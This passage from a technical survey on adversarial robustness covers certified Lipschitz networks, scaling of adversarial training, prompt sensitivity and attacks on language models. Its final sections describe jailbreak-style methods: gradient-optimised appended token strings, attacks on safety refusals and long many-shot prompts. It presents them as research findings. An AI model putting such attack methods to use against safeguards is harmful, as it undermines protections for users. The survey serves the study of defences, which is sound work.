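The activation function matters here for the same reason. ReLU halves the squared length of the gradient at each layer of a random network, so ten orthogonal layers with ReLU shrink the gradient about 32-fold. The absolute value and MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs, both avoid this loss. MinMax is equivalent to rotating each pair $(a,b)$ by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back, which gives $\max(a,b)$ and $\min(a,b)$. In an ordinary network, replacing ReLU with tanh leaves the product-of-norms bound unchanged, so the bound cannot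 explain any effect of the change on robustness.

The certificate takes one run of the network. If $M$ is the gap between the top two scores, the certified Euclidean radius is

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2}$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for one score falling while the other rises. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common choice, requires a gap of at least 0.2. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce gaps that large, so these networks use losses that reward large gaps.

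### Expressive power

A 1-Lipschitz network is less capable than an ordinary network at predicting numbers, because it can't represent a steep function, but it is no less capable at classification. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show this in *Pay attention to your loss*. If a classifier $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of them.

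They attribute much of the reported drop in accuracy to the training loss. Suppose two classes lie 0.4 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score with its boundary halfway between them can reach only 0.2 at the points nearest the boundary, which cross-entropy converts to a probability of 55%. The loss stays high even though the predictions are right, and training may reduce it more by widening the margins on easy inputs than by classifying hard ones correctly. Multiplying the scores by 20 inside the loss raises the probability from 55% to 98%. With a well-chosen factor, a small network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

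The argument applies only to predictions. Dividing the scores by $L$ also divides the gaps between them by $L$, so a fragile classifier remains fragile. The 2025 work on reflections still treats the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks as a problem. The two positions are compatible, because a network of fixed size may be able to represent the right decision boundary without also achieving wide margins.

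### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues report the following results on CIFAR-10. BRONet is the network built from reflections, and the radii are Euclidean.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
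| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The networks in the first two rows are close in size but used different losses, and they differ by only 0.6 points at the smaller radius. That radius is modest: if all 3,072 colour values change equally, each can move by only about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy but scored 2.6 points lower at the larger radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

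On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million weights and generated images, so the two models differed in both size and training data. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model that reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The previous Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy with 51 million weights.

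Five LipNeXt models with a billion weights each, ranging from 8 to 128 layers, were also compared on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at radius 1 varied only from 28.6% to 30.0%, with the best result at 32 layers. At that depth, making the model four times wider, which multiplies the number of weights by about 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Within this design, total size mattered far more than the balance between width and depth.

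LipNeXt still certifies fewer ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 than randomised smoothing did at 0.5 in 2019, although LipNeXt's certificates need only a single run and have no sampling error.

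## How much robustness do training methods, data and compute buy?

Most of the gains in robustness to attack have come from changes in training, not from new architectures. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. After adversarial training with generated images, the same architecture classifies 67.31% of the images correctly under that attack. Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 below use this attack and radius unless otherwise stated.

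### What one training step involves

Adversarial training usually uses a robustness weight of 1. In each update, an inner step runs PGD on every image in a batch, and an outer step trains on the perturbed images, adjusting the network's weights to classify them correctly. The attack must run again on the next batch because the network has changed and old adversarial examples may no longer fool it.

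Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps of 2/255 each for every training update. Together these steps can move a pixel by 20/255, enough to cross the full 16/255 width of the perturbation set. They estimate that such an update takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

A rough count of the compute gives the same figure. If running the network once takes one unit, computing gradients for both the activations and the weights takes about two more, so an ordinary update takes three. An attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights and takes about two units, so ten steps take 20. The method learns from both the clean and the perturbed image, which takes six, and one more run to get the clean predictions that the attack tries to change brings the total to 27.

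Adversarial training that uses less computation can leave a network with no accuracy under larger perturbations. "Free" adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient twice, once to perturb the image and once to update the weights. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest of four perturbation sizes but 0% at the two largest. With ten-step adversarial training, the same architecture kept 46.95% at the smallest size and 22.29% and 11.48% at the two largest.

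### TRADES

Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES, whose objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.8 to 0.5 in a two-class problem. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the loss at the perturbed point, $-\ln0.5=0.69$. The TRADES loss is the clean loss, $-\ln0.8=0.22$, plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, which is 0.19.

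The two terms correspond to the two parts of robust accuracy, correctness and stability. The second term doesn't use the label, so it also applies to unlabelled images.

In the 2020 entries in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the original TRADES network scored 53.08% and the original adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%, with the same architecture. Most of that difference probably comes from other changes in training, because TRADES was only 2.65 points better when Huang and colleagues trained one WideResNet by both methods. A comparison at a single $\lambda$ can also mislead, since the best value depends on the network's width.

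### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it goes on too long, a problem called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual pattern. Training starts with large weight updates and reduces their size at set times. Robust test accuracy jumps after the first reduction, which happens at epoch 100 in the paper's example, and then falls significantly as training continues.

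This probably happens because the network learns to be stable around its training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Similarly, Hou and colleagues proved that fitting noisy labels increases the worst-case error of very wide networks that are not adversarially trained.

Early stopping is the remedy that takes the least compute. It involves attacking held-out images at intervals during training and keeping the version of the network that does best. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) chose their versions using a subset of the test images. This can make the final scores slightly too high, though they used a different attack to compute those scores.

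Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow0.995\,\bar\theta+0.005\,\theta$$

The copy is mostly an average of the weights over the last few hundred updates, which smooths out recent fluctuations. Researchers then test the copy instead of the original network. Croce and colleagues list Huang's network with a narrow last stage at 62.54% robust accuracy with averaging and 61.56% without. Averaging takes extra memory but hardly any extra computation.

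Training on more images limits memorisation more directly. In the experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their scaling laws, the network saw almost every generated image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise any of them.

### Generated images

Researchers now produce most of the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures resembling the training set. The generator learns from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and can then supply millions of new ones. Entries in RobustBench give a rough idea of how much this adds:

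| Network | Weights | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Not generated | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 100 million, older generator | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 100 million, older generator | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million, older generator | 88.74% | 66.10% |
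| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | Newer generator | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 11-million-weight network trained with extra images from the older generator is slightly more robust than a network 24 times its size trained without extra images. With images from the newer generator, the 36-million-weight network is more robust than the 267-million-weight network trained with images from the older generator. Size also helps. When trained with the same images from the older generator, the largest network is 7.6 points more robust than the smallest.

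These entries come from several papers that also changed other parts of the training, so the differences are not due to data alone. Adding more generated images seems to help less than one might expect. Debenedetti and colleagues cite 63.58% for the 267-million-weight network with one million images from the older generator, so a hundred times as many images added only 2.5 points.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

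Adversarially trained networks usually classify fewer unperturbed images correctly than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts. Where accuracy was known for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5, the average loss was 4.0 points. Only two of the 186 networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

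One explanation is that some features help on clean images but are easy to change. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives an example, adapted here with different numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

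An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature moves at most from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only its sign is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, a typical input from class $+1$ looks exactly like an unperturbed input from class $-1$ whose strong feature is misleading. A model with 99.87% clean accuracy must classify nearly all of these misleading inputs as $-1$, so it must also misclassify nearly all of the attacked inputs, which puts its robust accuracy below 3%. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

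The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seems less severe on real images. In the table above, better training images raised the largest network's clean accuracy by 8 points and its robust accuracy by 13.6, so much of the apparent conflict on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of data. The 36-million-weight network trained with images from the newer generator is only 2.3 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network of the same architecture. That gap may understate the remaining trade-off, because the ordinary network was not trained on the generated images.

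On small networks trained without extra data, methods often trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares several methods on PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, AWP reaches 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR reaches 81.90% and 49.40%. In the table, the same architecture trained with 100 million generated images scores at least five points higher than both on each measure.

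Combining two networks can also reduce the loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one and reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The most robust single network on that list reaches 75.22% and 42.66%, so the combination is almost eight points higher in clean accuracy and less than one point lower in robust accuracy.

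Some of the remaining conflict between robustness and accuracy may come from the perturbation sets. If a perturbation of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog, a robust classifier has to label both pictures "horse", even though the correct label for the second is "dog".

### A power law from 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They used WideResNets with 36 to 266 million weights, between one and ten attack steps, and either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. Some runs added a million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best robust accuracy in each, and fitted

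$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

where FLOPs counts the arithmetic operations in training. Under this law, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which raises 60% to about 61.4%. The electricity bill goes up almost ninefold. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the computation. That last figure is very sensitive to rounding, though. An exponent of 0.015 would give about 30,000 times, and one of 0.005 would give tens of trillions.

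The power law describes one family of training recipes and does not predict results for others. The largest runs in this study took roughly $4\times10^{19}$ operations, by the formula for compute that Bartoldson and colleagues use, and Bartoldson's best network took about thirty times as many. Extrapolating the power law to that much compute raises the study's best score from 60.14% to about 62%, but Bartoldson's network reached 73.71% with far more and better generated images.

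Debenedetti and colleagues found signs that data mattered more. They trained a separate model to predict robust accuracy from a training run's settings, and its most useful inputs were whether the run used generated images, which loss it used, and how many weights the network had. When runs used generated images, the choice of loss made less difference and the number of weights made more.

They also could not reproduce the published accuracy of 63.58% for one recipe. Their version reached only 59.92%, even after they carefully checked the code and settings. Under their own power law, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times the computation. They ran each setting only once, so part of the gap could be chance, but small details of training clearly matter a lot here.

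### A law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality of the generated images as well as their number. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images each. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of another network's representations of generated and real images. The FID is 0 when the statistics match, and their generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

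For $N$ weights and $D$ training images, one of their fitted laws for the TRADES loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^\beta}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a fitted exponent, not a perturbation size. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower, and it is higher when the images are worse. It is 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76.

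The law accurately predicted the loss for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it. It fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated form, which gave similar conclusions.

For a fixed amount of computation, the law gives the best balance between network size and number of images. With good images, the two should grow at almost the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and trained on about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, more of the computation should go into a larger network.

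The researchers used these estimates to choose new training runs. One network, with 79 million weights, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record for a standard WideResNet was 70.69%, from a network with 267 million weights that took the same amount of computation to train. Their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The law also implies that halving the size of an optimal network increases training computation by only about 10%, because training on more images can make up for the lost weights.

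Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy and found that robust accuracy levelled off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. They put human performance at around 90% too, and estimated that matching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their largest run.

The ceiling is less certain than the advice on network size because it depends on the form of the law. The formula includes a floor on the loss, so fitting it always produces one. The researchers also fitted a simple power law without a floor to the best runs. For images with an FID of 1.76 and $10^{25}$ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the first law's floor of 0.56. The two laws diverge only at several thousand times the computation of any run in the study.

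### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked the ceiling by having three members of the team and GPT-4 classify the perturbed versions of the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. The people's average accuracy on these images was about 64%. If they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the fitted ceiling.

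People did about 25% better on the clean versions, so the perturbations caused most of these errors. However, people saw the clean versions second, and having already studied each picture may have helped them.

The team called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four people who classified it named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. Standard scoring counts the network's answer on such an image as an error, even though the answer is sensible. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

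This correction slightly favours the network because the team looked for invalid images only among its errors. Removing those images could only raise its score, and any invalid images it happened to classify "correctly" stayed in the count.

The human figure of 90% is also not a robust accuracy for people, because the attack searched for perturbations that fooled the network. Perturbations chosen to fool people might have lowered it. Only three people were tested, all on the research team, so the close match between their accuracy and the fitted ceiling is weak evidence for the ceiling's exact value. The examples still show that at 8/255 a perfect score is the wrong target for some images.

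### RobustBench since 2024

The network with 73.71% robust accuracy still ranks first on CIFAR-10 in the copy of RobustBench's model list that Ecosyste.ms dates to March 2025. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse, a modified version of the same architecture, first at 75.28%, but the model list gives MeanSparse 73.10%. RobustBench records each model's lowest accuracy under any valid attack, so a stronger attack may explain the lower figure.

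On ImageNet, where the standard radius is 4/255, the best entry is a large Swin transformer with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. Neither scaling study trained models on ImageNet, so this result doesn't test their predictions.

The forecast of slow progress on CIFAR-10 has held so far. The best score rose from 44% to 66% between the original work on adversarial training and late 2020, then by about eight points up to 2024, with no clear improvement since. The predicted ceiling remains untested because the record is 16 points below it. Progress could also be slow because few groups want to use $10^{22}$ operations on a dataset of small images.

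### Size without adversarial training

A more optimistic result comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong after an image is altered. Fitting it against the number of weights $N$ gave

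$$\text{success rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}N$$

so a model with ten times as many weights had a success rate about 13 points lower. The same calculation for training images gave 3.2 points. Larger models usually had more training images, and a joint fit that separated the two gave 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 for data.

The success rate averages six kinds of alteration: random changes of colour and brightness, two types of geometric mask over the picture, changes involving everyday objects, standard corruptions such as blur and noise, and artistic renditions of the same classes. None of these involves searching for a change that would fool a particular model. In terms of the four quantifiers, the success rate measures average-case robustness over a mixed collection of changes, and it puts no useful limit on worst-case error. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether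 the trend holds for gradient-based attacks.

There is good reason to doubt that larger models resist adversarial attacks better if they are trained without adversarial examples. In RobustBench, an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 39.48% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images but 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The larger ViT-B/16 that Tang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples did almost as badly at 2/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, with less than half as many weights as a ResNet-50, keeps 25.32% at 4/255.

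The fitted line is only a rough guide, even for the alterations it covers. It predicts a success rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models, but the measured rate was 10.3%. That model has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Differences in training can therefore change the success rate nearly as much as a tenfold difference in size. The line also reaches 0% at about 35 billion weights and is negative beyond that, so the actual trend must flatten before then.

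The 36 models differ in architecture, image resolution and training method as well as size, so the trend within one family is better evidence of the effect of size. Zimmerli and colleagues report that larger DINOv2 models were more robust when all of them were trained on the same images.

Larger networks are also more robust to worst-case attacks when they are trained on such attacks. RobustBench lists four adversarially trained ConvNeXt networks from one paper. The largest has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 57.70%, compared with 49.46% for the smallest. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 77.00% compared with 72.72%, so part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better classification of unperturbed images.

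## Do larger language models resist varied and hostile prompts better?

Larger language models usually give more consistent answers to reworded questions, but changing a prompt's format can shift their scores as much as it shifts smaller models' scores. Size alone does not reliably protect a model against deliberate attacks. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights, so these findings may not hold for the largest commercial models.

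### Perturbation sets for text

The perturbation set of an image can be a ball, because slightly changing every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Text can't be changed by equally small amounts. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and one can measure distances between these lists, but most points near a token's list don't correspond to any token.

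A robustness test for text needs versions of a prompt that all have the same correct answer. Researchers change the format (capital letters, separators), the order of the answer options or the wording, or they add irrelevant text. Some of these sets are small enough to test completely. For example, four answer options have only 24 possible orders. But if each of 20 words has five possible synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ versions, or about 4 quadrillion, and many of them will no longer mean the same thing.

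Most of the work in preparing paraphrased prompts is checking that they keep the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A model then checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a second model checked that the two logically implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

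Even if only 4% of paraphrases were flawed and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one flawed paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions.

### Measures for harmless variation and for attacks

Let $a(t)$ be a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark when every question uses template $t$. The usual measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread:

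$$\max_t a(t)-\min_t a(t)$$

The spread in accuracy across templates can hide instability on individual questions. Suppose a model answers one half of the questions correctly under template A and the other half under template B. Its accuracy is 50% under both, so the spread is 0, yet whether it answers any given question correctly depends on the template.

Faghih and colleagues therefore also count the questions that a model answers correctly under every phrasing. This is robust accuracy, with the tested paraphrases as the perturbation set. In the example, robust accuracy is 0%, although the model answers 100% of the questions correctly under at least one phrasing.

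An attacker can change the wording of a prompt or add nonsense text. Many attacks append a string of tokens to the prompt and search for a string that produces the wrong behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct responses that the attack makes incorrect. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 76% against that attack.

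### How much of the spread comes from scoring

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy can differ by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

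GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the spread of almost 46 points depends heavily on the worst character. Testing more characters can only increase a spread, so spreads from studies with different numbers of prompts are hard to compare.

A rigid scoring rule can also mark correct answers wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) scored multiple-choice answers by their first character. When a prompt asked five models to reason before answering, their average accuracy on a science test appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, because the responses began with words like "Let" or "First" instead of the letter of an option. When each model had to add a final letter to the same reasoning, the average rose to 81%.

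Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) found the same problem with another common method, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. On the same science test, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, ranged from 25% to 90% over 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

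They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. That seems right for average accuracy, where gains and losses on different questions can cancel, but their human ratings show that individual answers still vary. People rated the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The answers under all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on the hardest multiple-choice test.

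A judging model can introduce its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge may be sensitive to how its instructions are worded, and argues for measuring this sensitivity instead of assuming that a judge removes the problem.

### Does sensitivity fall with size?

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, a family of open models. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third column counts problems where the original wording gave a different result from the most common one over all wordings, and the last counts problems where the wordings did not all give the same result.

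| Weights | Accuracy on the original wording | Original differs from majority | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Larger models are more consistent, but they are also more accurate, and a model that gets nearly every problem right can rarely give conflicting answers. Models of different sizes but similar accuracy had similar consistency. Llama 3.1 8B, with 84.9% accuracy, gave conflicting answers on 28.5% of the problems, not much less than the Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. This suggests that on these problems size improves consistency mainly by improving accuracy.

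The trend can reverse on questions that models almost always get wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the smallest Qwen model got none right and gave conflicting results on only 8% of them, while the largest got 4% right and gave conflicting results on 35%. The small model's stability is useless, like that of an image classifier that gives every picture the same label.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on questions with three wordings each, shuffling the answer options eight times per wording. For each question, he calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings. Converted back from the logarithmic scale he uses, the averages were:

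| Llama 3.1 | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.220 | 0.264 |
| 70 billion | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| 405 billion | 0.104 | 0.074 |

The first step looks large partly because Choi kept only questions that the 8-billion model had answered inconsistently. The step from 70 to 405 billion is a fairer comparison, and variation there hardly changed on general knowledge but fell by about a third on mathematics. But a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion weights varied more on mathematics than one with 4 billion (0.061 against 0.045).

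Training can partly substitute for size. Choi fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to restate each question and check that its answer stayed the same. Its variation on general knowledge fell from 0.220 to 0.162. On mathematics it became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

Results for format are more mixed. Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version when the separator changed, and on one common-sense test its spread was larger, at 40 points against 29 for the 8B. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports a similar pattern across prompts for the older Llama 2 chat models, whose standard deviation rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion weights to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though average performance improved.

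Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and spread among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion weights. The rank correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 over five benchmarks. With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate trend. But differences between individual models were too large to be due to chance. When judging whether film reviews were positive, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, had a spread of 8 points, while Mistral 7B had a spread of 50.

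Models that also take images show no consistent trend with size. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that accuracy varied less across formats in a larger Qwen2.5-VL model than in a smaller one (2.6 points versus 7.1) but more in a larger Gemma 3 model (5.9 versus 3.9). In *Promptception* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights was more sensitive than models with 8 and 38 billion, which were about equally sensitive.

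The clearest evidence in favour of size uses a measure of what happens inside the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score for the correct answer into the effects of groups of words. In the phrase "green hand", an old idiom for a beginner, the effect of the pair beyond that of each word alone is

$$v(\text{green, hand})-v(\text{green})-v(\text{hand})+v(\text{neither})$$

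where $v$ is the score when the model sees only those words and the others are masked. The researchers then changed the format of the prompt and measured how much each large effect changed, on a scale from 0 for no change to 2 for a reversal of sign.

Across 50 open models, the averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Even the lowest value matches what would happen if every effect became about 4.5 times as large. Within a family, sensitivity fell as models grew. It also fell after instruction fine-tuning, and it dropped sharply when the prompt included one worked example. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even when both used a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because a change of format sends the same input to different experts.

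But these effects can change a lot without changing the answer. In most cases where the prediction stayed the same, most of the large effects were still unstable. So a larger model's lower score on this measure does not imply a smaller spread in accuracy.

### Attacks on models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of whether larger language models better resist deliberate attacks. They made classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more harmless of two responses, and checking whether two passwords match.

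Each attack added a short string to the text. One used random tokens, one used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, and one built the string token by token, keeping the most promising candidates. The additions left the correct label unchanged by design in two tasks, and the researchers checked this on a sample of examples in the others.

Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among the Qwen models, larger ones seemed to resist attacks better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

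A seventh task measured whether Qwen chat models refused harmful requests, and here larger models were consistently harder to attack. These models had already received safety training, which may explain the difference. The set of requests also differed between models, because each model was tested only on those it had refused before the attack. These were 56% of all the requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest.

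In the classification tasks, Howe and colleagues then added adversarial training. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. Models that began with an advantage kept it through training without widening it.

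### Whether computation favours attack or defence

Attackers can also spend more. In these experiments, success rose smoothly with the computation spent on an attack, with and without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this cost rises with the defender's spending on training. Their fitted lines on spam have the form

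$$\text{attack cost}\propto(\text{training cost})^s$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for instance, ten times as much adversarial training would make the attack only about three times as expensive. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

The exponent describes how the required computation grows, but not whether the attacker or the defender uses more. A defender trains once, while this attacker has to search again for every text. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the computation in a model's original training succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used about as much computation as ten such attacks. The attacker's disadvantage shrinks if one successful string works on many texts.

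For larger models, the lines also start higher, so an attacker needs more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The trend comes from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights and one method of defence, so it is a weak basis for a forecast about much larger chat models. Part of the increase arises because every step of an attack runs the model, and a larger model takes more compute to run. Qwen models of different sizes took a similar number of steps to attack.

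Larger models can be more vulnerable to some attacks. Howe and colleagues cite work on long prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour, which are often more effective against larger models that accept longer prompts. These attacks exploit a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which also makes the model more useful.

### More reasoning before the answer

Models trained to reason can spend more computation on a single answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) increased the computation that two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used while under attack. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero without any adversarial training for the task. Extra reasoning did not help against some other attacks.

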